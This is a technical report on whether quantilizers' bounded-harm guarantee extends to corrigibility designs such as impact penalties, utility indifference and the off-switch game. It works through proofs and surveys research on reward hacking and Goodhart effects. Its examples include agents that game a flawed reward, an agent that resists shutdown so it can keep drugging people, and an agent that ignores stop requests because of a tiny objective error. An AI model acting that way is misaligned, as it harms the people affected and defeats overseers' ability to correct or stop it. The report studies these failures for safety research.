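# Extending the quantilizer's error bound to impact measures, utility indifference and off-switch designs

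## The quantilizer's bound and the designs it might be extended to

An artificial agent is corrigible if it readily lets the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. Researchers have proposed several designs for corrigible agents, mostly as mathematics, and anyone who builds one will get something slightly wrong. The objective may differ from the intended one, the agent's model of the world or of its overseers may be inaccurate, or its planning may fall short of what the mathematics assumes. Any such difference between the design and the agent as built is an implementation error. The question is whether a small implementation error causes only a small amount of damage.

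A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random among the better options in a trusted source of actions. A short theorem limits its expected harm to a fixed multiple of the expected harm from actions drawn directly from that source. This is a degradation bound, a theorem that limits the loss by a function of the size of the error. The loss is proportionate if it is at most a constant times the error, with a constant small enough for the bound to be useful. The quantilizer meets this standard, with qualifications.

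Such a bound can't be taken for granted, because a search for the highest-scoring option tends to end where the score is wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe an experiment that used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its own circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalises the problem by treating a learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour. Training on that sum pushes a system toward outputs where the sum is high, and in one small example the rate of acceptable outputs falls even though the reward looked predictive in training.

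### Agents, shutdown and three other designs

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an expected utility maximizer takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. The usual model for tasks with many steps is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. A policy assigns to each state either one action or a set of probabilities over actions.

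Soares and colleagues study correction through the simplest case, a shutdown button. Their agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have a first attempt at a utility function for the task, which may be flawed, and a second utility function that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine the two so that the result meets five desiderata:

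1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In every other respect it pursues the ordinary task.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that satisfied all five items on the list. The list doesn't distinguish degrees of failure, so an agent fails the second item whether its incentive to block the button is very weak or strong. It also doesn't relate the size of a mistake in the utility function to the harm that follows.

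Three families of design try to secure some of this behaviour. In the first, designers subtract an impact penalty from the objective. The penalty grows with how much an action changes the world, or changes what anyone can still achieve in it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), for example, measures the change in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Soares and colleagues were sceptical of a narrower approach, explicit penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent keeps its incentive to deceive and gains an incentive to search for methods that the penalty's definition misses. An impact penalty covers more behaviour, but the same worry applies to whatever its measure leaves out.

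Utility indifference adjusts the objective so that the agent expects equal utility whether or not a shutdown happens. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal as joining two utility functions with a switch, in such a way that the agent preserves the switch and neither prevents anyone from pressing it nor causes anyone to press it. If the payoff for shutdown is too low, the agent has an incentive to prevent the press, and if it is too high, to provoke it.

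The off-switch game models an agent that is unsure of the human's preferences and can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. Waiting benefits the agent when the human's decision carries information the agent lacks. But uncertainty alone does not guarantee that the agent will defer to the human. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, whatever turns out to produce it. This agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

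All three designs keep a maximizer and change what it maximizes, whereas the quantilizer changes how it selects an action. Keeping a maximizer makes the designs sensitive to error, because a tiny error can change which action ranks first, and the loss then depends on how bad that action is, however small the error was.

### The definition and the proof

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 paper, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI announced her work in *New paper* (2015), and the abstract there begins with an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't account for whether the agent causes a crash.

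The design needs a base distribution $D$, which gives a trusted probability $D(a)$ to each action $a$. A natural choice is the distribution of what competent people do in the same situation. It also needs the agent's own estimate $U(a)$ of how good each action is, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions by $U$. Starting from the top, it gives each action the probability $D(a)/q$ until the total reaches one. The last action to enter gets only the probability that remains, and everything below it gets zero. With $q = 0.2$ and five actions the result looks like this:

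| Action | $U$ | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| D | 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

The average $U$ is 2.1 for the base distribution, 4.0 for the quantilizer and 5 for a maximizer. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

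The proof has two steps. The first shows that $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action $a$, where $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of taking $a$. The two sides are equal for actions above the threshold, and the left side is zero for actions below it. The threshold action receives the probability that remains after the actions above it have received theirs. Together with those actions, it has a base probability of at least $q$, so giving it $D(a)/q$ would bring the total probability to at least one. The remainder is therefore at most $D(a)/q$.

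For the second step, let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, for example the true expected damage from action $a$ compared with doing nothing, counted as zero where the action does no damage. Multiply both sides of the cap by $c(a)$ and add up over all actions:

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}.$$

Expected cost under the quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times expected cost under the base distribution. The designers don't need to specify the cost function $c$, because the bound holds for every non-negative $c$, including costs they never thought of. The cost must be non-negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. If costs could be negative, a hidden benefit could offset a hidden harm in the base distribution while the quantilizer keeps only the harm.

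Suppose that one action is disastrous and that the base distribution assigns it a probability of one in a million. At $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. If the disastrous action has a cost of a million units and every other action has a cost of zero, the expected cost is 1 under the base distribution and at most 100 under the quantilizer. A maximizer whose flawed objective ranks the disastrous action first always takes it, so its expected cost is a million.

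The estimate $U$ does not appear in the final inequality. A wrong objective or a wrong model of the world changes how actions are ranked, but neither can raise an action's probability above its cap, so the bound holds however large these errors are. An error in $U$ does reduce the agent's usefulness. A quantilizer with a nonsensical objective samples at random from a strange part of the base distribution, which may be harmful but stays within the bound. The base distribution and the sampling procedure do have to be right. Sampling is simple when $q$ is not too small, since the agent can draw many actions from the base distribution, rank them, and choose at random among the top fraction. Drawing 100 actions and taking the best obeys the same factor of 100, because an action must be drawn to be chosen, and the probability of drawing it is at most 100 times its base probability.

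### From harm to performance

A designer also wants to know how well the agent will do by the true standard. Write $U^*$ for the true utility, and let $k$ be the average amount by which $U$ overestimates $U^*$ under the base distribution, with underestimates counted as zero. The overestimate is itself a non-negative cost, so the same inequality gives

$$E_Q[U^*] \;\ge\; E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

For a fixed $q$, the bound on how far the agent falls short of the utility it expects is proportional to $k$, its average error over trusted behaviour. People can hope to measure $k$, and the bound doesn't require a limit on the worst error over all possible actions. If the average overestimate is 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.2 at $q = 0.1$. At $q = 0.01$ the bound rises to 2, which is useless if utilities run from 0 to 1.

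The guarantee is a little weaker when measured against the best conceivable score. If the base distribution's actions have $U$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction $q$ averages $1 - q/2$, and the guarantee is $1 - q/2 - k/q$. This is largest at $q = \sqrt{2k}$, where it falls short of 1 by $\sqrt{2k}$. With $k = 0.02$, $q$ is 0.2 and the guaranteed score is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for plain imitation. Halving the shortfall requires reducing the error $k$ to a quarter of its size.

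An earlier design for many-step problems, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), also involves a square root. The agent observes false rewards in some states, called corrupt states. It explores until it has visited every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. The threshold is one minus the square root of the fraction of states that are corrupt. If one state in a hundred is corrupt, the threshold is 0.9, so even an agent that avoids the corrupt states may lose a tenth of the reward. The regret, meaning the shortfall from the best achievable reward, approaches zero as the corrupt fraction does, but more slowly.

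### Why no other rule gives more for the same protection

Taylor proved that the $q$-quantilizer has the highest expected $U$ of any action-selection rule that keeps expected cost to at most $1/q$ times the base cost for every non-negative cost function. When the cost falls on a single action, this condition caps that action's probability at $1/q$ times its base probability, so a rule that meets the condition for all cost functions must obey the cap on every action. Under these caps, a rule maximizes expected $U$ by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is the definition of a quantilizer.

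Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result as a contest with an adversary, who puts the whole hidden cost on the action with the highest ratio of probability under the strategy to probability under the base distribution. If the strategy ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, the adversary can make that action arbitrarily costly without changing the base distribution's average cost, so the loss has no limit. Carey points out that methods that maximize a weighted sum of task reward and similarity to demonstrations lose the guarantee in a continuous action space, because they choose a single action and any single action has base probability zero. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that language-model training often includes a penalty for divergence from a reference policy, but that penalty applies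 to an average over outputs, and the proof above needs a limit on the largest ratio.

### When the hidden part of the reward can help as well as hurt

Carey's main theoretical contribution is to relax the assumption that the part of the reward missing from $U$ can only be a cost. He writes the true reward as $U + I$, where $I$ is the implicit reward that the designer failed to write down. He assumes only that the average of $I$ under the demonstrations is no worse than $-k$. The rationale is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it by example. Because $k$ is a net figure, benefits can offset harms, and the conclusions depend on how much they can offset.

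The table continues the example of utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, with $k = 0.02$ and $q = 0.2$. Each entry is the true score that a method can guarantee. The numbers illustrate Carey's formulas but are not his own.

| What is known about $I$ | Imitation | Quantilizer | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 0.48 | 0.80 | none |
| Never above 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | none |
| Never below −0.3, no upper limit | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
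| No limit either way | 0.48 | none | none |

When $I$ has an upper limit, the quantilizer gives the best guarantee of any method, provided the designer tunes $q$. In the second row, a possible hidden benefit of only 0.1 halves the guarantee, because ordinary actions might all have that benefit and so conceal a rarer and larger harm, which the quantilizer could multiply by five. Raising $q$ to about 0.49 brings the guarantee back to 0.61.

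With a lower limit and no upper one, the quantilizer is never the best choice. The adversary can put the maximum harm on every action the quantilizer might take and balance the average with large benefits on the actions it has ruled out. The quantilizer then suffers the same 0.3 loss as the optimizer and starts from a lower $U$. (As printed, Carey's optimality theorem for this case caps every strategy's guarantee at both the imitator's and the optimizer's, which cannot be right when the optimizer guarantees 0.70 and the imitator 0.48. The proof supports the larger of the two as the cap, and that is enough for his conclusion.) With no limits, the adversary can exploit any departure from imitation by putting a harm on an action the agent takes more often than the demonstrator does and a matching benefit on one it takes less often, so that the two cancel only for the demonstrator.

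These negative results follow from measuring the error as a net average. If $k$ counts only overestimates, as in the earlier inequality, the guarantee of $E_Q[U] - k/q$ holds whatever the hidden benefits are, but $k$ may be much larger. Ordinary human actions may have large, unpredictable consequences, good and bad in nearly equal measure, in which case the overestimates could be enormous even though the net error is small. Readers of a claimed bound of this type should check which of the two averages it uses.

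### Three simulated tasks

Carey also tested the idea in three environments, each a standard test problem with a changed reward. In Mountain Car-RR, a car sits between two hills. The true score falls by one point at every time step, but the training reward is how far to the right the car is. In Hopper-RR, a simulated hopping robot earns its true score by staying up and moving forward, but the training reward is how far it leans forward. In Video Pinball-RR, the training reward is the game's own score, and the true score subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play. Carey compared them with networks that copied all of the play and with agents that maximized the training reward.

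In all three environments, the maximizers scored high on the training reward and low on the true one, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizer also clearly beat imitation in Hopper-RR at $q = 0.01$, though larger values of $q$ made little difference there. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so the paper's abstract overstates the results when it reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. The methods section also gives a range for $q$ of 0.125 to 0.5, which excludes the value that produced the one clear win over imitation.

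The quantilizers did not beat imitation in Video Pinball-RR. Theory would have predicted otherwise, because this is the only one of the three environments where the hidden reward has an upper limit and the guarantee applies. The amount of data may be one reason. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper-RR, 901 for Mountain Car-RR and 380 for Video Pinball-RR, so the top one per cent comes to about 38, 9 and 4 recordings. A network that learns pinball from four games may well play worse than one that learns from 380, however good those four are.

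### Errors in the base distribution

Carey names two sources of error in his experiments that the theorems do not cover. The quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, and the networks only approximated the behaviour they copied. The first error matters more to anyone who hopes to rely on the bound, because all trust in a quantilizer depends on trust in its base distribution.

Its effect is easy to calculate, though the calculation is an elementary exercise and not a published theorem. Suppose that the agent samples from a learned distribution $\hat D$ in place of $D$. Let $d$ be the total variation error, the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of actions, and let no action cost more than $M$. Moving a share $d$ of the probability to other actions can raise the expected cost by at most $dM$, so the learned distribution has an expected cost of at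 most $E_D[c] + dM$. The quantilizer multiplies this by $1/q$:

$$E_{\hat Q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{E_D[c] + dM}{q}.$$

In the earlier example the base cost was 1, the disaster cost a million and $q$ was 0.01. A total variation error of one part in a thousand, which would be an excellent result for a learned model of human behaviour, raises the limit from 100 to 100,100. At an error of one part in a hundred, the limit exceeds a million, which is the expected cost if the disaster were certain. The bound is therefore vacuous once $d$ reaches $q$. If the whole error consists of extra probability on the disaster, and the objective ranks the disaster first, the quantilizer does take it with a probability of about $d/q$, so the weak bound is not an artefact of loose reasoning.

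The limit on harm grows in full proportion to the error if error is instead measured as the ratio of learned to true probability for each action. If the learned probability of every action is at most 10 per cent above the true one, the cap and the limit on harm both rise by 10 per cent, with no term in $M$. But this condition must hold for every action separately, including those too rare to appear in the data. After 3,835 recordings without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be about 0.08 per cent by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials, at 95 per cent confidence). A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could raise that to nearly 8 per cent.

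A base distribution can be exact and still be unsafe to select from. Choosing from the top fraction $q$ amounts to $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection, or 6.6 bits at $q = 0.01$. If the base distribution describes the actions of careful people, this selection mildly improves on what they do. But if it is uniform over computer programs, and $q$ is small enough to find one that works, the quantilizer could select the same programs that a dangerous optimizer would find. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and the lack of a base distribution that is exact, safe and competent at the task is a good reason for that judgement.

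### Many decisions in a row

The bound so far concerns one decision. An agent that makes ten thousand independent decisions, each with a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Under the base distribution, where the chance is one in a million per decision, the figure is about 1 per cent. If total cost is a sum of separate costs and earlier choices do not affect later situations, the bound on the ratio of expected costs stays at $1/q$.

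The bound can grow much faster when the cost depends on a combination of actions. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of $T$ steps can multiply the probability of each action by up to $1/q$, and so the probability of a particular sequence by up to $(1/q)^T$. With $q = 0.1$ and six steps, that factor is a million. The agent can instead rank whole sequences and quantilize once, which keeps the factor at $1/q$ but makes the selection at each step weaker. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, its utility is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform. If it quantilizes each choice at one eighth, its average utility is 1.875 and it can multiply expected cost by up to 64. Quantilizing the pair at one eighth lowers the average utility to about 1.67 and the maximum factor to 8.

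Taylor gives an example in which the assumption of separate costs fails badly. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution assigns equal probability to each. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. Each of the agent's choices is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. Yet the full sequence could encode the source code of a hostile AI, which random trading would practically never produce.

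Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed a version for Markov decision processes that lies between these two extremes and that she calls quantilal control. Its unknown cost is a penalty on states, summed over time with the usual discounting. Let $\sigma$ be the trusted base policy, and let $Z_\sigma(s)$ be the discounted share of time that it spends in state $s$. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the same share for a candidate policy $\pi$. A penalty that averages at most one under the base policy can average at most $\max_s Z_\pi(s)/Z_\sigma(s)$ under the candidate, by the same argument as before with states in place of actions. The quantilal policy is the one that maximizes

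$$E_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $R$ is the reward that the designers wrote down and $\eta$ expresses how far they think it overestimates the true one under the base policy. Small choices that compound toward a rare state now count in full, because the ratio refers to the time that the agent ends up spending there and not to its choices one at a time.

A two-state case shows the trade-off. Suppose the base policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a state with reward 1 and the rest in a state with reward 0. The agent can choose any split. If it spends a share $x$ of its time in the better state, where $x$ is above 10 per cent, its reward is $x$ and its penalty is $\eta \times 10x$. If $\eta$ is 0.05, the agent should spend all its time in the better state, for a guaranteed value of 0.5. If $\eta$ is 0.2, extra time there adds more penalty than reward, so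 the best policy has the same split as the base policy.

Kosoy showed that the best policy need not depend on the history or, with geometric discounting, on the time, though it may have to randomize. Computing it is not much harder than ordinary planning. Her follow-up, *computing an exact quantilal policy*, reduces the problem to a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The unknowns are the discounted shares of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints make those shares consistent with the transition probabilities, forbid any state that the base policy never visits, and apply the penalty for each remaining state. Dividing an action's share by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there.

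The analysis covers the trading example only if the state includes the other computer's record, but a million-bit record makes the number of states so large that a method "polynomial in the number of states" is still impractical. The method also needs the transition probabilities to calculate how much time a policy will spend in each state. A wrong world model can therefore make the agent miscalculate the ratio that limits the harm, whereas for a single decision it could only make the ranking wrong.

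## How to set up a bound: which error, which loss, which argument

The quantilizer tolerates some kinds of error but not others. A claim that a design tolerates small errors therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of error, the units it is measured in, and the loss that is meant to stay small. These choices usually determine which kind of proof is available, so it is best to make them before looking for one.

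### Naming the error

The agent's objective $U$ may assign the wrong values to outcomes and so differ from the intended objective $U^*$. The worst-case error is the largest gap between the two over all situations and actions, and the average error is the mean gap over the situations and actions sampled in training or testing.

The size of a mistake in the code is a poor guide to either number. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies agents that learn what a human values from the actions the human recommends. In his main example, one path has a true reward of $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 and only the human knows which, but a programmer mistakenly writes a plus sign instead of the minus. When $\theta$ is 1, the agent expects 54 from a path worth −50. The error is 104 units, and a bound that grows with the error gives no useful guarantee at that size.

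Total variation is a convenient measure of the error in a world model's probabilities. If utilities span a range $R$, an error of $d$ in the probabilities of outcomes shifts an action's expected utility by at most $dR$. Over many steps the shifts accumulate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, a standard result is that an error of at most $d$ in every transition changes the value of a policy by at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $d = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which corresponds to looking about a hundred steps ahead, this bound is 9.9, where the largest possible value is 100. With the same $d$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, or about a thousand steps, the bound is 999 out of 1,000, which is almost vacuous.

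The agent's model of the human should have its own entry, although the human is part of the world. Its error is the probability that the human decides differently from what the agent predicts. If the agent infers its objective from human behaviour, a wrong model of the human also gives it a wrong objective, so the mistake counts twice.

Planning error, written $g$ below, is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best available plan, measured by the agent's own objective. An agent whose parts all performed well in testing can still fail because the environment has changed. The error is then a distance between the test environment and the new one.

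A bound covers only the errors included in its assumptions. Carey points out that a wrong prior (the probabilities an agent starts from) or a badly chosen discount rate can cause the same trouble as the sign error he describes, and that a system built to handle some of these errors is still incorrigible with respect to the others.

### Naming the loss

Three losses are common: lost utility, measured by $U^*$; the probability of a violation, such as ignoring a shutdown command; and harm, a quantity that is never negative. Converting a bound on one into a bound on another requires an extra assumption. For example, if a violation causes at most $M$ harm and nothing else causes any, expected harm is at most $M$ times the probability of a violation. A bound on lost utility does not by itself bound the probability of a violation, as an example below shows.

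"Violation" also needs a definition, and the literature has no standard one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the shutdown button with a more general shutdown request and requires obedience only in specified circumstances. It also drops the requirement that an agent avoid causing such requests, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. An agent that finds a fault in itself and reports it so that its operators will switch it off violates Soares and colleagues' desiderata but not the newer definition. The probability of violation for this behaviour could therefore be one or zero, depending on which definition a theorem uses.

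### Choosing the argument

The quantilizer's argument relies on a limited change of probabilities. It needs a trusted distribution but tolerates any error in the objective. A margin argument needs compliance to outscore violation in the objective by more than the error. The usual argument for a changed environment is continuity, meaning that the agent behaves similarly in two environments that are close in a suitable distance. Online calibration adjusts a threshold as results come in, to hold the long-run rate of violations near a target. It needs few assumptions about the agent, but somebody must be able to observe the violations and the agent must survive them.

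Most designs in the corrigibility literature keep a maximizer, so they have to rely on a margin. Two lemmas cover the basic case. They are elementary exercises worked out in this report, not published theorems.

### The value-loss lemma and the margin lemma

Suppose that $U$ and $U^*$ differ by at most $e$ on every action. Let $b$ be the best action by $U^*$, and let $a$ be the action that maximizes $U$. Then

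$$U^*(a) \;\ge\; U(a) - e \;\ge\; U(b) - e \;\ge\; U^*(b) - 2e.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $a$ has the highest $U$. A perfect maximizer of the wrong objective therefore loses at most $2e$ of intended utility, and an agent with planning error $g$ loses at most $2e + g$. The factor of 2 is necessary because if two actions have intended utilities $2e$ and 0, the agent may value both at $e$ and choose the worse one. An "action" can be a whole policy, in which case $e$ can include the error that a wrong world model adds to the estimate of the policy's value.

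This proportionate bound holds for a maximizer because the condition limits the error on every action. The previous section warned that a tiny error can change which action ranks first and so cause a large loss. Here the ranking can still change, but the top action can't be much worse than it looks, because the objective overrates it by no more than $e$.

Now suppose that every violation falls short of the best compliant action by at least a margin $m$ in $U^*$, and let $v$ be the probability that the agent commits a violation. Each violation costs at least $m$ of intended utility, so the agent's expected loss is at least $vm$. The value-loss lemma limits that loss to $2e + g$, which gives

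$$v \;\le\; \frac{2e + g}{m}.$$

The table applies this to an agent that receives a request to stop. The objective is wrong by at most $e = 0.02$, and the values are constructed to show the worst case.

| | Comfortable margin | Margin near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Complying, as intended | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Best violation, as intended | 0.400 | 0.799 |
| Complying, as built | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Best violation, as built | 0.420 | 0.819 |
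| Choice of a perfect maximizer | complies | violates every time |
| Intended utility lost | 0 | 0.001 |
| Limit on $v$ if $g = 0.01$ | 0.125 | 50 (vacuous) |

In the right-hand column, the agent loses a thousandth of a unit of utility and always ignores the request. An error of 0.0006 would have been enough to cause this. The agent would count as nearly perfect under a theorem that limits only the utility lost. But people press a stop button partly because they suspect that the objective itself is mistaken, so the true loss from ignoring them may be far more than 0.001.

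The formula for $v$ changes gradually with $e$, but the behaviour it describes can change abruptly. In the objective as built, compliance still leads by at least $m - 2e$. If that lead is positive, only bad planning can cause violations, and the same argument gives $v \le g/(m-2e)$. In the left-hand column this is about 0.028, well below the 0.125 in the table. A perfect planner never violates while $2e < m$ but may always violate once $2e > m$, so the straight line $2e/m$ lies above a step function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) likewise separates model error from planning error and divides their sum by margins.

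The line is more informative for an agent that meets many situations. The worst error over actions can differ between situations, so let $\bar e$ be its average, and $\bar g$ the average of $g$, over the situations the agent actually meets. Averaging the lemma gives an overall violation rate of at most $(2\bar e + \bar g)/m$. The error can be averaged over situations in this way, but within each situation it must still be the worst over all actions.

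Designers can try to enlarge the margin, but this has limits. Multiplying the whole objective by ten multiplies both $e$ and $m$ by ten, so their ratio, which is what matters, stays the same. A penalty on violations increases the margin only for the violations its definition covers. A penalty proportional to delay also leaves only a small margin for short delays. If the penalty is one unit per hour, ignoring a request for a day loses 24 units, but ignoring it for one second loses 0.0003. An agent that reconsiders every second faces that tiny margin each time, so an error too small to matter once can postpone shutdown for hours. A fixed penalty for any delay would avoid this.

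### Why a low average error is not enough

Training and testing measure the error only on sampled actions, so they don't establish the worst error over all actions. Optimization then moves the agent away from the sample.

An agent has 10,000 possible actions, with utilities between 0 and 1. The learned objective rates all but one correctly, and the best of these is worth 0.9. The remaining action is a disaster worth 0, but the objective rates it 1. Under uniform sampling, the average error is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 randomly drawn actions has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the disaster. An agent that maximizes the learned objective always picks the disaster and loses 0.9 compared with the best action.

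Elementary arguments generalise the example in two directions. If a sampling distribution gives the disaster a probability $\delta$, the average error it causes is at most $\delta$, so for any average error above zero there is a data distribution under which a maximizer can lose everything. But if the distribution is fixed and gives every action a probability of at least $\delta$, an average error of $\bar\epsilon$ limits the worst-case error to $\bar\epsilon/\delta$, and by the value-loss lemma the maximizer's loss is at most $2\bar\epsilon/\delta$. Sufficiently low training error therefore guarantees low loss under such a distribution. This guarantee is useless for language models because there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Some of them must have a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and no training run will bring the average error down to that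 scale.

A reward function that is wrong in only a few places can still lead to a poor policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes three randomly generated Markov decision processes in which the researchers altered the reward on just three state-action pairs. In each process, they picked a poor policy and added a bonus to the three pairs it visited most. The optimal policies for the altered rewards ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The researchers set the bonuses to produce such results, so the figures are evidence of how much damage three wrong entries can do, but not of how often ordinary training errors do it.

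### Between the average and the worst case

A useful bound can exist between these extremes if the agent stays close enough to the distribution on which the error was measured. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) derive such a bound in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for a language model that produces candidate answers and an imperfect reward model that scores them. They measure the reward model's error by its mean square, $\varepsilon^2$, over the base model's answers. To measure how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, they use its coverage coefficient $C$, the average of the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over answers $y$ drawn from $\pi$. $C$ is 1 when the two policies are identical and becomes large when $\pi$ concentrates on answers the base model rarely gives.

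The link between the two is a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz). If $\Delta(y)$ is the size of the error on answer $y$, then

$$E_\pi[\Delta] \;=\; E_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\Delta\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon .$$

The new policy's average error is at most $\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error on the old policy, $\varepsilon$. A quantilizer's ratio never exceeds $1/q$, so its $C$ is at most $1/q$, and its true utility falls short of the predicted utility by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $q = 0.01$, this bound is 0.2. The previous section's bound, for an average overestimate of 0.02, was 2, which is too large to be useful. The new bound is tighter because it requires a small root-mean-square error, which is a stricter condition since squaring gives much more weight to rare, large errors. For example, a reward model that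 is wrong by a full unit on 2 per cent of answers has an average error of 0.02 but a root-mean-square error of 0.14.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. For any method of choosing answers and any achievable $C$ of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of a policy with coverage at most $C$ by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this minimum loss is 0.01 at $C = 16$ and 0.25 at $C = 10{,}000$. So the loss can be proportionate to the error, but the constant depends on how unusual the good answers are under the base model.

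The common method of drawing $N$ answers and returning the one with the highest score does not reach this limit in general. Its guarantee has one term that shrinks with $N$, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, and another that grows like $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$, because more draws also include more answers that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of $N$, the loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so an error of 0.001 can lead to a loss of about 0.01. Their alternative penalises the average squared ratio of its answer probabilities to the base policy's. It matches the lower limit up to a constant, and its guarantee does not worsen as $N$ grows. In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy under the common method rose with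 $N$ and then fell, while the penalised method kept its gains.

The choice of distance matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, usually penalises Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. As an illustration, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by about 2, all of it spurious, at a KL divergence of about 0.006. If the policy instead produces errors above a million, once in a million answers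 where the base model has them once in a trillion, it gains the same 2 at a divergence of about 0.00001. Raising the threshold further brings the penalty as close to zero as desired while the spurious gain stays the same. A quantilizer can't do this because it caps the probability ratio, which is a thousand in the first case and a million in the second.

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is itself unbounded and light-tailed. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found little to exploit: using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have required 13.35 units of divergence and raised reward by only about 0.02. However, these models were small, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors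 are independent of utility.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the general form of such results. If a function limits the proxy's error for every policy at a given distance from the base policy, then for any policy the optimizer can reach, the proxy overestimates the true reward by at most the function's value at the greatest reachable distance. The proof is immediate, and the only difficulty is finding the function. When rewards are bounded, a constant function always works, but the constant may be too large to be informative. When the error is unbounded and heavy-tailed and the distance is KL divergence, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that no finite function exists.

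### Whether errors grow or shrink

All these bounds take the size of the error as given. Researchers disagree about how that size changes as agents become more capable and help design their successors.

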